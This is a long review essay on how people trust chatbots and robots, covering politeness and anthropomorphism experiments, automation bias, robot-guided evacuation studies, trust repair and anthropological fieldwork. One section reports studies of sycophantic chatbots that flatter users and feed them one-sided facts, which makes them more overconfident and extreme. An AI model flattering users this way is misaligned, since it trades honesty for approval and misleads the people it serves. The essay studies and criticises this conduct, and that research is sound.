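*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a 2026 study of how people talk to language models, predicts that people will still respond to chatbots partly as they do to people, because chatbots are newer than desktop computers and much better at conversation. In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) tested a similar idea. They gave 1,684 people a series of written tasks to complete with a chatbot, randomly varied whether it had no icon, a robot icon or a human face, and counted markers of politeness in what people typed. Politeness declined as people worked, rose briefly at the start of a second task, and declined again. It lasted longer when the chatbot had a human face.

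The effect of the face is good evidence of a social cause, because the researchers assigned the faces at random and a picture adds nothing to a chatbot's competence. They also found that politeness faded faster than it does between people, but they compared their results with an existing set of human conversations, which may have differed in other ways. The decline fits Heyselaar's idea that familiarity weakens social responses, although it happened within one session rather than over a generation. According to *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, some researchers propose that experienced users gradually develop separate habits for dealing with machines and stop applying the ones they use with people.

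The politeness experiment tested whether people apply a social rule to a computer at all, not whether they treat a computer as they would treat a person. There is fairly good evidence that people treat the two differently. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please an interviewer when they believed it was human than when they believed it was a computer. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants told a chatbot more about themselves, and found it more supportive, when the researchers led them to think it was a person.

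A chatbot's words can make people feel closer to it, while knowing that a machine wrote them can have the opposite effect. Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that an AI created more closeness than human partners did when it was labelled as human. Its words were evidently enough to create that closeness, but it lost its advantage over humans when it was labelled as an AI.

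### When the adviser seems human

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) examine trust in advice more directly than research on closeness and politeness does. In an online experiment with 1,256 people, they varied how human-like a financial advice system appeared and asked participants how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. They also measured cognitive trust, which is based on the adviser's apparent competence, and affective trust, which is based on its apparent warmth and concern.

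Overall, people who found the adviser more human-like trusted it more in both senses and saw less risk in its advice. Among participants with little financial knowledge, human-likeness went with more cognitive trust and less perceived risk, but among knowledgeable participants it went with more perceived risk. This is worrying for a bank's customers, because a human manner seems to reassure the people least able to check the advice.

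But the random assignment covers only part of this argument. Reani and colleagues assigned the designs, whereas their analysis starts from how human-like each participant *found* the adviser, which they did not assign. This starting point is sensible because two people can experience the same screen differently, and their experience is presumably what affects trust. However, a person who already trusts chatbots may both find them more human and worry less about their advice, and the analysis could mistake that for an effect of human-likeness. The same problem affects the step from trust to perceived risk.

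The effects of a human style may also be shrinking. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. The style still made users feel more as though somebody was there, but most effects were smaller than in the original experiment. A pleasant manner also doesn't excuse bad work, according to the 2026 robot experiment *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*.

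### Chatbots that flatter

Flattery is a clearer case of a machine gaining trust that its accuracy doesn't justify. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Nass's group had already found that people like a computer better when it flatters them.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those with the flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that judged its chatbot by user satisfaction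 would have chosen the flattering one.

Flattery usually combines telling people that they are right with giving them only the facts that support them. Steve Rathje and colleagues separated the two in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people who discussed political topics with chatbots. Agreeable chatbots made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. The one-sided facts changed people's opinions, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable, so removing only the validation would leave most of the persuasion in place.

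These experiments involved short conversations. Longer ones might do more harm, and *Technological folie à deux* describes how a chatbot and a user could reinforce each other's beliefs. In its simulation, a language model played a user who worried that colleagues had left them out of lunch. Another model scored the user's messages for paranoia, and the scores rose as the conversation went on. Because the user was simulated, this illustrates a possible mechanism but isn't evidence about people.

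### Answering for the result

Experimenters can also keep the machine the same and change what the person is accountable for, as Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other available, correct information. It produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't indicate it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction despite contrary evidence.

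Students flew a simplified flight simulation. They had to keep a marker on a moving target and watch a set of gauges, with help from an automated aid that was usually right but sometimes missed an event or gave a false instruction. The gauges were always accurate, so a student who checked them could catch every error. The researchers told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance, and others that they would have to justify the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or their tracking of the target. Another group did not have to justify anything.

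Holding students accountable for overall performance or accuracy reduced both omission and commission errors, but holding them accountable for speed or tracking did not. Apparently only the first two gave them a reason to check the gauges. Skitka and colleagues traced omissions mainly to lapses of attention, and commissions partly to not looking at the gauges and partly to believing the aid over them. So a hospital that holds nurses accountable for how fast they answer an alarm should not expect them to question the alarm more carefully.

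When Mosier, Skitka and others tested professional airline pilots in a simulator in 1998, making them accountable to the experimenters made no reliable difference. An experimenter's request may add little for people whose employer and passengers already hold them responsible. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers hadn't assigned that feeling, so conscientiousness may explain both the feeling and the checking.

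### Students, imagined scenarios and small effects

The pilot study also supports a common complaint about experiments that only ask people to imagine a situation. During the flight, the automated system falsely reported an engine fire, and every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots said that they would only reduce an engine's power on such a warning. If trained pilots mispredict their own behaviour in an emergency, researchers should be careful with experiments that rely on imagined situations.

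In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 102 Colombian students, with an average age of 19, 30 short imagined scenarios in which someone needed guidance, some factual and some about relationships. In each, students moved a slider towards an AI such as ChatGPT or towards a human adviser. The analysis used a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence that builds up noisily over time until it reaches one of two limits. The drift rate, which measures how quickly and in which direction the evidence builds up, averaged −1.26 in factual scenarios, towards the AI, and 0.70 in social ones, towards the human. The starting point was close to neutral, at 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that students had no general preference before they read the scenario.

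This reversal is large, and it is believable because earlier studies also found that people prefer AI for factual questions and other people for personal ones. It is weak evidence about reliance, however, because nothing happened to students who chose badly. The AI also always appeared on the left. That can't explain why preferences reversed between scenarios, but a habit of favouring one side could have hidden a starting-point bias towards the AI or the human. The researchers also report an average correlation of 0.74 between drift rates and students' confidence, but they calculated both from the same slider responses, so some agreement was inevitable.

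Researchers can address the limits of imagined scenarios by using real ones, as Cheng and colleagues did with their participants' own quarrels, or by attaching money to the choice, so that expressing an opinion has a cost. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, by Niszczota and Grützner (2026), participants could give up some of their own payment to reduce the earnings of people who had used a language model for a task.

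Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment resemble each other, but it doesn't make students and online volunteers resemble the nurses or pilots a reader may care about. This matters most when the two populations differ in something that changes the effect. In the financial experiment, knowledge reversed the direction of the effect, so a student's reaction to a human-like medical adviser may not resemble a doctor's. Online samples also include people who click without reading. The second study in *AI Communication Tone and Consumer Judgment* recruited 845 people and kept 703, after removing those who answered implausibly fast or failed a test for bots. Such exclusions improve the data as long as they don't remove more people from one group than from the other, which would undo the random assignment.

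Researchers can also mislead themselves by trying several analyses and reporting the one that gave the result they wanted. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, makes this harder. Niszczota and Grützner posted their preregistration with their data, materials and code, so anyone can check whether they followed the plan. These practices were not routine when Nass began his experiments.

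Larger samples reduce the influence of chance, but the number of people needed rises steeply as the difference being tested gets smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, an experiment needs about 16/*d*² people in each group. That is 64 for a difference of 0.5, which is how Heyselaar arrived at her target, and 400 for a difference of 0.2.

Effects of that size may be worth finding because they can add up across many users. Suppose people accept a chatbot's wrong answers 20% of the time, and a friendlier manner raises their inclination to accept by 0.1 standard deviations. If inclinations follow a bell curve, they now accept about 23%. No individual user would notice the change, but people would accept about 29,000 more of every million wrong answers. This argument works only if the effect lasts, though, and politeness in *Mind your manners* was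 already fading within a session.

### From weeks to months

In one of the few longer experiments, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. After four weeks, neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. With about 327 people for each type of chatbot, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would probably have shown up, so large effects of the voice are unlikely over that period. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but this may be because lonely people use it more.

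Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, likewise found no significant overall effect on people's social lives after 21 days. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it influenced their relationships more, but again, the study had not randomly assigned them to see it that way.

Both experiments studied individuals who each had their own chatbot, but people in an organisation influence one another. If half the nurses on a ward get the warm-voiced alarm, the others will hear it too and learn about it from colleagues, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the voice. The hospital could assign whole wards instead, but the number of wards would then limit the precision. A hospital with 12 wards has only 12 units to randomise, however many nurses it employs. Over several months, staff also leave, managers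 rewrite the protocol and engineers update the model, so by the end nobody may be using the alarm that the experimenter assigned.

Accountability is even harder to reproduce in an experiment. Skitka's students had to explain themselves to one experimenter about one task. When Adam Hart refused the fluids in Nevada, the charge nurse could demand an explanation immediately, and if he had been wrong, his employer or a court might have demanded one later. An experiment can estimate how much any one of these demands changes, on average, how much people check a machine's output. A researcher would have to spend time on the ward to learn which demands nurses worry about and what they do when the demands conflict.

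## The robotics view: watch what people do around a working machine

The airline pilots who shut down an engine then said that they would only reduce its power, which is a good reason to watch people instead of asking them. Researchers in human-robot interaction put a person in a room with a robot, give the person something to lose, have the robot offer guidance, and record what the person does.

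The possible loss makes the behaviour informative about trust. Alan Wagner's slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* illustrate this with the game in which one person falls backwards and another should catch them. Someone who stays upright gets 6 points whatever the partner does, and so takes no risk. Someone who leans back gets 12 points if the partner catches them and nothing otherwise. Leaning back earns more points on average only if the chance of a catch is above one half, so a player who wants points and leans back has revealed something about how they judge the partner. Answering a questionnaire carries no such risk. McKenna and colleagues, in a review and meta-analysis, note that research on trust in robots often overlooks the vulnerability of the person who trusts.

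Another reason to stage the situation is that frightened people may respond to robots differently. Most studies of robots involve calm people in homes and classrooms. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that people in an emergency are tense, confused and easily influenced, and may react to a robot without considering how well it performs. He adds that recordings of people's movements often conflict with what they say they did.

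Wagner's group chose to study building evacuations, where mistrust can also be fatal. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. People also tend to leave by the door they came in through, even when another is closer. A robot with current information about the exits could help if people follow it.

### A fire alarm at Georgia Tech

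Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it fail. They recruited 26 people at Georgia Tech, paid them $10 each, and did not tell them to expect an emergency. A robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each person to a conference room. Thirteen people had an efficient guide. The other 13 had one that, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), led them into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before it reached the right one.

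While participants sat in the conference room with the door closed, filling in a survey about robots and reading an unrelated magazine article, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing its white arms toward an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

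All 26 followed the robot. The researchers had expected the bad guide to lose its followers.

This doesn't prove that the earlier mistakes had no effect. If bad guidance had reduced the true rate of following to 75%, all 13 people would still follow in about one experiment in 40. The 100% result in both groups also hides any difference in how much people trusted the robot, because it shows only that everyone had enough reason to go along.

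The team then tested worse robots on another 16 people. For some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told them that it had broken down. For six others, it gave bad directions during the emergency itself, pointing to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way in. Even then, most people did not leave by the safe way they had come in. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited beside it for further instructions, and 3 left through the marked exit. Since all of the first 26 followed, 11 of the last 16 must have followed and 5 did not. Groups of five or six are too small to show how badly a robot must fail before people stop following it.

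### Why did they follow?

Wagner's explanation is that people think robots know more than they really do and never make mistakes. The team also suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. These explanations differ, because people may obey a fire warden whom they consider no better informed than themselves.

A more awkward possibility is that participants thought the fire was fake. They knew they were in a university experiment, and Wagner's slides report that they gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their ratings of their own confusion changed noticeably. Anyone who realised the fire was fake risked nothing by following the robot, so their behaviour is no better evidence of trust than that of the player who stays upright. Participants may also have wanted to complete the study properly, and following the robot was the first thing the researchers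 had asked them to do.

The smoke also makes the result harder to interpret. It filled the hallway people had entered through, so a sensible person might have tried the back of the building even with no robot in sight. Few participants noticed the exit sign, so many of them probably never weighed it against the robot.

Later experiments address parts of this. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), also from Wagner's group, researchers set off a smoke alarm on unsuspecting people in the middle of another robot experiment, and the robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The researchers ran 112 people, alone and in groups, and report that 95.28% followed. (No whole number out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so they probably excluded a few people.) The original result was therefore not a fluke of a small sample.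 But these people also knew they were in a robot study, so they may still have followed because they wanted to cooperate.

A 2017 field study by Serena Booth and colleagues, which Wagner summarises in his slides, removed that cause. A robot asked students to let it through a secure dormitory door. The students did not know they were in an experiment and had recently received a security warning. When the robot had an excuse for entering, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 students said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. This is good evidence that people take risks for robots even without an experimenter to please. But holding a door is also ordinary courtesy, and the study did not involve an emergency such as a fire.

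Wagner's 2021 review describes a virtual experiment that gave people another source of guidance. Remote participants saw a robot lead them to a meeting room, with or without mistakes, and then an emergency occurred. The robot offered to take them to an exit on the right, either by leading them all the way or by directing them to a second robot further on. Some participants also saw a crowd running to the left. The percentages are those who followed the robot:

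| | Robot leads all the way | Robot directs people to another robot |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | under 12% | 3% |

The crowd reduced the share of people who followed the leading robot by 30 percentage points, and a mistake by the robot reduced it by more than 30 further. So people in the virtual building did remember the mistake, and acted on it most when they had somebody else to follow. The robot at Georgia Tech may have had so much influence partly because it was the only guidance people noticed. Wagner also mentions a physical test by another group, led by Evangelos Boukas, in which only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot.

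Together, the experiments weaken the explanation that people behaved as they did because the fire was staged, but they don't separate the effect of authority from that of an exaggerated belief in what robots know. The label "Emergency Guide Robot" suggests both authority and knowledge. A researcher could vary the label and the robot's apparent information independently, but it is hard to run many staged emergencies because participants might panic and hurt themselves, an ethics board has to approve the plan, and people on a campus would find out within a few days.

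Designers have to decide before the answer is known. Wagner wants evacuation robots to do no harm, and to be authoritative because people are slow to leave a building. But an authoritative manner would presumably make people follow wrong directions as readily as right ones. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) instead cites overtrust, legal liability and ethical concerns as reasons to build robots that keep out of the way during an evacuation and don't guide anyone.

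### Obeying a robot

A group at the University of Manitoba studied authority more directly by asking participants to rename computer files by hand, a dull but safe task. Half had a human experimenter, a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The other half had a Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot with a child-like voice, which the researchers introduced as having advanced artificial intelligence. When someone wanted to stop, the experimenter or robot answered with a series of prods, much as in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. According to the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), the prods began with "Please continue. We need more data" and ended with "The experiment requires that you continue". Participants who kept refusing could leave.

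*Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports that people obeyed a robot, though less than they obeyed a man. The researchers had expected people to ignore the robot. In the larger series of experiments in *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), about half of the participants carried on under a robot's direction after saying that they wanted to stop. Neither the robot's body nor its apparent autonomy made a detectable difference. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that the authority people think the robot has may be what counts.

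One objection is that people who obeyed the Nao were really obeying the university that had put it in charge. This is a fair objection to any claim about robots as such. It matters less for workplaces, where an employer nearly always backs a machine's instructions, as happened with the sepsis alert when Adam Hart's charge nurse repeated her order. People can also obey a robot without trusting it, as the nurses in Modesto did when they had to evaluate every alert.

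### Trust after a mistake

At Georgia Tech, people followed a robot that had just got lost. But when the same research group had people navigate a virtual maze with a robot's help, their self-reported trust dropped by 53% if the robot performed poorly (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017, *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*).

Esterwood and Robert (2022) define trust repair as an effort to restore trust after a real or perceived violation, and list its usual forms as apologies, denials, explanations and promises. *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, a 2015 paper by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, was one of the first studies of trust repair in robotics. According to Wagner's slides, a robot in a virtual office took people to a meeting by a roundabout route, and later offered to guide them in an emergency. In between, it might say "I'm very sorry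 it took so long to get here", promise to be a better guide next time, or explain that it had had trouble seeing the room but had fixed its camera. In some versions, the robot blamed the programmers for supplying the wrong map.

The first round had 844 participants and a later one had 800 more. Apologies and promises could restore trust, depending on when the robot made them. On one of Wagner's charts, trust was about 23% when the robot made its statement just after the mistake, and about 70% when it did so as people were deciding which exit to take. With a smaller survey, which presumably left less time between the two moments, the figures were 33% and 58%. That fits Wagner's hypothesis that people soon forget both the mistake and the apology.

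These are large differences, but the wider literature is much less encouraging. Esterwood and Robert's 2025 meta-analysis covers 22 studies with 3,763 participants, and compares each repair strategy with no repair because trust may recover by itself once the robot works properly again. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, quotes Esterwood as saying that the average effect is statistically significant but "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations did best. The average may hide a few well-timed statements that work, or the early virtual experiments may have been unusually favourable to such statements. Testing a single apology script probably wouldn't show which explanation is right.

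It's also unclear whether a robot's designers should want trust repair to work. An apology doesn't improve a robot's ability to find the exit. The statement "I fixed my camera" is relevant if true, but an evacuee can't check it. Trust repair improves calibration only if the robot has become reliable again. Otherwise, it persuades people to follow a machine that will get lost again. Most of this research concerns failures of ability. In 2022, Esterwood and Robert found that researchers had not explicitly examined failures of benevolence, such as a robot ignoring a person's feedback or acting against their wishes.

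### The person behind the robot

The robot at Georgia Tech went into the wrong room because a hidden researcher drove it there. Roboticists call this the Wizard of Oz method, after the man behind the curtain, and use it to study how people react to abilities that robots don't have yet. As late as 2021, Wagner knew of no robot outside simulations that could lead evacuees all the way to an exit by itself. The method also lets researchers show every participant the same mistake, which a real navigation system would not reliably make.

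A hidden operator matters little in a study of how people respond to a robot they believe is autonomous, but it matters a lot in a study of calibration. The robot had no reliability of its own to compare with people's trust, because its errors followed a schedule the researchers had written. One could even say that participants were right to follow it, since the person at the controls did not want them to get hurt. Real robots also fail in ways that nobody scripts. Wagner warns that a robot with an outdated map could lead people to an exit that no longer exists.

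The operator can also influence the result. An operator who sees a participant hesitate may unintentionally pause the robot a little longer or turn it back towards them, and may do this more in the group where they expect people to hesitate. Random assignment can't prevent this, because the operator's behaviour comes after participants are assigned. It helps to give the operator a fixed script and not tell them which group the participant belongs to.

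When a robot composes its own replies with a language model, researchers no longer need a hidden person to speak for it, so they can observe how people react to the system's real mistakes. But each participant hears different words. If people in one group obey the robot more often, the cause could be the feature the researchers varied or a chance difference in the robot's replies.

It is hard to judge whether these findings apply to a chatbot, which has no body. People understand a robot's directions about equally well on a screen and in person. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2016), in *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities Across Virtual, Remote and Physical Robot Presence*, tested this with simulations, videos and real robots, but asked people only what the robot meant, not whether they would obey it. They cite other work that suggests people are more likely to follow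 a robot that is physically present. The contrast between the virtual maze and the smoky corridor seems to support this, but those two experiments also differed in payment, task and apparent danger, and the Manitoba group found no effect of the robot's body on obedience. A fair test would give the same warning in the same corridor through a robot for some people and through a telephone for others.

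### The same robot on different wards

Robinette's participants spent only a few minutes with their robot. An experiment that short can show how people react to a machine in front of them, which is what the designer of an evacuation robot needs to know, since most people would meet one only once. But a nurse may meet the same delivery robot several times a shift for years. In *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (2012), Lee, Kiesler and colleagues put a snack-delivery robot into a workplace and noted that researchers still knew comparatively little about such repeated encounters.

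*Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) reports earlier ethnographic fieldwork in a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot, and found that some units received it better than others. Boinot's *A robot as a co-worker?* summarises the reasons. In the post-natal unit, emergencies were less frequent than elsewhere, staff had fewer tasks to juggle, and a maintenance worker who did not have to transport patients was always there to load the linen. Staff could plan around the deliveries, and they came to see the robot as a useful and even necessary colleague. Staff on units with more emergencies and less predictable work had worse relations with it.

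No one could have predicted this from the robot's navigation. Testing it with volunteers in an empty corridor would have shown how people react to the robot, but not whether anyone was free to unload it. Because the units in the fieldwork differed in many ways at once, Mutlu and Forlizzi could not isolate the effect of workload as an experimenter might. Still, their explanation is plausible, and it agrees with more recent work on nursing. Georgadarellis and colleagues (2026) conclude that robots currently suit auxiliary and background roles best, and that a larger role in patient care depends partly on designs that fit clinical workflows.

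Close observation can also change what counts as following a robot. The evacuation experiments mostly treated it as a yes-or-no outcome. Reyes-Cruz, Reeves and colleagues (2026) instead used video of a robot-guided tour to study how visitors began to follow, kept following and found a place to stop. They found that visitors had to organise all this among themselves.

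## The anthropological view: trust and control arise in everyday practice

Anthropologists' main argument for fieldwork is that a study can measure only the categories its designers chose beforehand, and they can't know which categories matter in a workplace until somebody has spent time there. For example, a researcher who records only whether visitors followed a robot will miss how they did it.

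Anthropologists also doubt that trust explains as much as other researchers suppose. During the pandemic, commentators often called trust between citizens, experts and institutions crucial to raising vaccination rates. In *Technologies and infrastructures of trust*, Weichselbraun, Galvin and McKay (2023) treat such statements as a starting point for inquiry and ask who is calling for trust when people lament its absence. For example, a manager who complains that staff don't trust new software has usually already decided that they should.

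### Plans and what people do with them

The best-known fieldwork of this kind concerns a photocopier. In the early 1980s Lucy Suchman was an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. Customers had complained that one of the company's large copiers was too complicated, and computer scientists at the centre built a help system for it. Users told the system what job they wanted, such as two-sided copies of a bound report. The system matched the job to a stored plan and displayed the instructions one step at a time, moving on when the copier's sensors registered that a step was complete.

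In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman describes filming pairs of people as they used the system for the first time. She chose pairs because two puzzled people will discuss the problem aloud. She transcribed the films into columns. One column held the users' words and actions that the machine could not detect, and another held the few actions it could, such as opening a door, pressing a button or emptying a paper tray. The remaining columns held what the machine displayed and what its designers had meant by it.

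With the columns next to each other, a reader can find the moment at which the users' understanding and the designers' plan came apart. Suchman distinguished two patterns, shown here in simplified form:

| | What the users did | What the machine could detect | What happened next | What the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Asked for several copies of a bound report, saw one sheet come out and suspected a mistake | A copied page | The screen showed the next instruction | A loose master copy first, then the full set |
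| Garden path | Misread an instruction and did the wrong thing | The same signal as for the right action | The screen showed the next instruction | The step that follows a correct action |

Users who had made a mistake without realizing it took each new instruction as confirmation that they had done the last step properly, as they would if a colleague beside them had said "now do this". Although Suchman did not present her work as a study of trust, these users were relying on the copier to detect their mistakes, which it couldn't do. A questionnaire about the copier would probably not have revealed this reliance.

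She concluded that plans do not determine what people do. Her example is a canoeist who studies a stretch of rapids and decides to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut to the right. The plan puts the canoeist in a good position to begin, but once in the water, they respond to the current with skills that were not part of the plan. People use plans to prepare for action and to explain it afterwards, but the action depends on circumstances nobody could specify in advance. If this is right, a designer can't control what users do by writing clearer instructions, because users have to work out what each instruction means for the page in front of them.

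Many AI researchers of the time held that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, or internal representations of the world, and that intelligent action consists of making plans out of these symbols and executing them. Herbert Simon had helped to found the field on this idea. In *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993), he and the psychologist Alonso Vera objected that Suchman and others with similar views were attacking a position nobody held. They argued that a plan can be a strategy that selects each action according to the current situation, rather than a fixed list of steps. Researchers had already built programs of this sort, including one that steered a vehicle along a road. Simon and Vera added that even the robots offered as proof that machines could act without symbols had internal states that qualified as symbols.

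Suchman replied, in effect, in the same issue of *Cognitive Science* that she had never denied that people make plans. She wanted to know how people use plans, along with instructions, objects and other people, in observable activity, whereas Vera and Simon wanted to explain the mental mechanisms involved.

The two sides also disagreed about what evidence could settle the matter. Vera and Simon treated a working program as evidence, arguing that if a symbolic system can respond flexibly to its surroundings, flexible behaviour is no argument against symbols. That is correct, but a program that does what people do may do it in another way. Suchman's evidence was film of people using a copier. Her films can't refute Vera and Simon's theory, because if a plan may include "look around and then decide", some plan will fit almost anything a person does. For the same reason, the theory predicts very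 little. The copier's plan was specific enough to be tested, and the films showed that it was wrong. The engineers couldn't blame unskilled users, since an earlier film of Suchman's shows Allen Newell, Simon's longtime collaborator, struggling with a colleague to make two-sided copies.

From the mid-1980s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent several years in American laboratories studying the people who built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement from rules. In essays collected as *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2001), she describes how the builders treated knowledge as something inside the expert's head that they could extract by interview and transfer to a machine. They seldom watched the expert at work, so they missed what the expert did without thinking or knew only with colleagues' help. When doctors declined to use the finished systems, people in the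 field called this a problem of "user acceptance", but Forsythe suspected that the builders had left out something the doctors needed. Her suspicion still applies to any company that tries to increase trust in a product because people aren't using it.

### A feeling about what happens next

The design anthropologist Sarah Pink, who uses ethnography in work on new technologies, has given the fullest account of what trust would be if Suchman's general approach is correct. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

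1. Everyday life is uncertain, and people constantly improvise to deal with it.
2. Trust is a feeling about what is going to happen next. It rests largely on familiarity, and a person can have it without ever having judged that a machine or an organisation deserves it.
3. The feeling arises from the whole of a person's circumstances, including the place, the task, the other people present and what happened last time. A technology is only one part of these, and the circumstances keep changing.
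4. Therefore trust is not something that a product can contain or a company can win and keep. A designer can at most ask how a technology might become part of circumstances in which people feel trust.

Pink and her colleagues extend the conclusion to trustworthiness, which on their view is not a fixed property of a system either.

The second premise is the main difference between Pink and the psychologists. A nervous passenger who boards an aircraft is willing to depend on it, and so trusts it by Mayer and colleagues' definition. But the passenger does not feel confident about the next few hours, and so does not trust the aircraft by Pink's definition. Because the two definitions describe different things, findings about one need not contradict findings about the other.

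Pink's conclusion is right if she means that no feature of a product guarantees trust, and companies that advertise "trustworthy AI" as though it were a component should take this into account. If she means that features make no difference, the chatbot experiments are evidence against her, since a human face was enough to keep users polite for longer. A designer could presumably shift trust in the same way, on average, without controlling it in any particular case.

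Her claim about trustworthiness has some support, though it looks odder at first because an alarm's error rate seems to be a property of the alarm. When the same alarm goes off on a ward with fewer septic patients, it is less likely to be right, so how far it should be believed depends on where it is used. It doesn't follow that this depends on everything, or that nobody can work it out beforehand.

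In 2024 Pink and colleagues, some of them software engineers, published a study that applied these ideas to people who make and sell AI systems or use them in industry. They interviewed nine people: four software engineers, a software team manager, two people in marketing and strategy, and a chemical engineer and a mechanical engineer who worked with automated systems. Because of the pandemic, they interviewed each person by video call for about an hour, and asked participants to share their screens to show the tools they described.

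The nine reasoned from experience, and none used an academic theory of trust or mentioned their industry's programmes for trustworthy AI. One developer pointed out how much diners trust a cook, who could easily make them ill. The relationships they associated with trust depended largely on their jobs. A product manager thought about persuading clients, and a lead engineer thought about letting her developers decide how much they could deliver. The people in marketing trusted their colleagues to have tested the software before anyone sold it.

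Jason (a pseudonym), a mechanical engineer, managed a coal mining team with a machine that steered itself underground. Older miners often took over and drove it by hand, though Jason thought the computer did better than they did every day. By his estimate, the miners' judgement was right 90% of the time, and in the other 10% they broke or bent something and held up the work. An engineer would call this disuse, perhaps correctly, but Jason also noticed that he could see the machine's accuracy from where he sat, while the miners never looked at the computer that stored the results. They were being asked to trust figures they couldn't see over fifteen years of driving experience. Jason also admitted that he felt he had to babysit the machine himself.

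That suggests an easy experiment, showing the miners the results, which nobody would think to try if they blamed the problem on age or stubbornness. The study doesn't show whether this would work. The researchers also report no interviews with the miners, so readers know the miners' reasons only through their manager, a gap that should concern an anthropologist.

Another participant, a team leader called Henry, described how trust in his software could break when he had changed nothing. Somebody combined it with other services in a way he had not considered, and he had to go back and repair it. This fits Pink's third premise, but other answers fit it less well. Most participants spoke of trust as something to be gained or given, a view Pink rejects, and regarded trustworthiness as a quality of the software. Two software engineers wanted to measure it, and one imagined a government giving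 tax relief to headphones that scored well. Pink and colleagues conclude that people in the industry experience trust as a changing relationship. The interviews support that for several participants, but those same people also hold the ordinary view that software deserves trust only if it is good.

### Predictions that need an interpreter

Hour-long interviews can show how people talk about trust, while longer fieldwork can follow what they do with a machine's output. In studying this use, anthropologists have compared predictive software to divination, the use of a set procedure to find out what is hidden or still to come.

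Jennifer Cearns and Hannah Knox (*Cambridge Journal of Anthropology*, 2024) did fieldwork in one of the poorest boroughs in the United Kingdom, where the council was introducing machine learning to identify children at risk of harm. *Artificial intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry by Cearns (2026), describes how a private company's software combined public agencies' records about parents and produced a risk profile for each child, based on factors such as the parents' mental health and money troubles. The council hoped to reach children before anyone mistreated them.

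Everyone involved believed they were serving the public good. The data scientists thought they could prevent harm by predicting what people would do. The social workers resisted the idea that a person is predictable, because it implied that the person could not change. Much of a social worker's job is helping parents change, so a prediction based on the parents' past casts doubt on the point of the work. The social workers' objection would stand even if the software were accurate, though a survey might have recorded it as low trust in the software.

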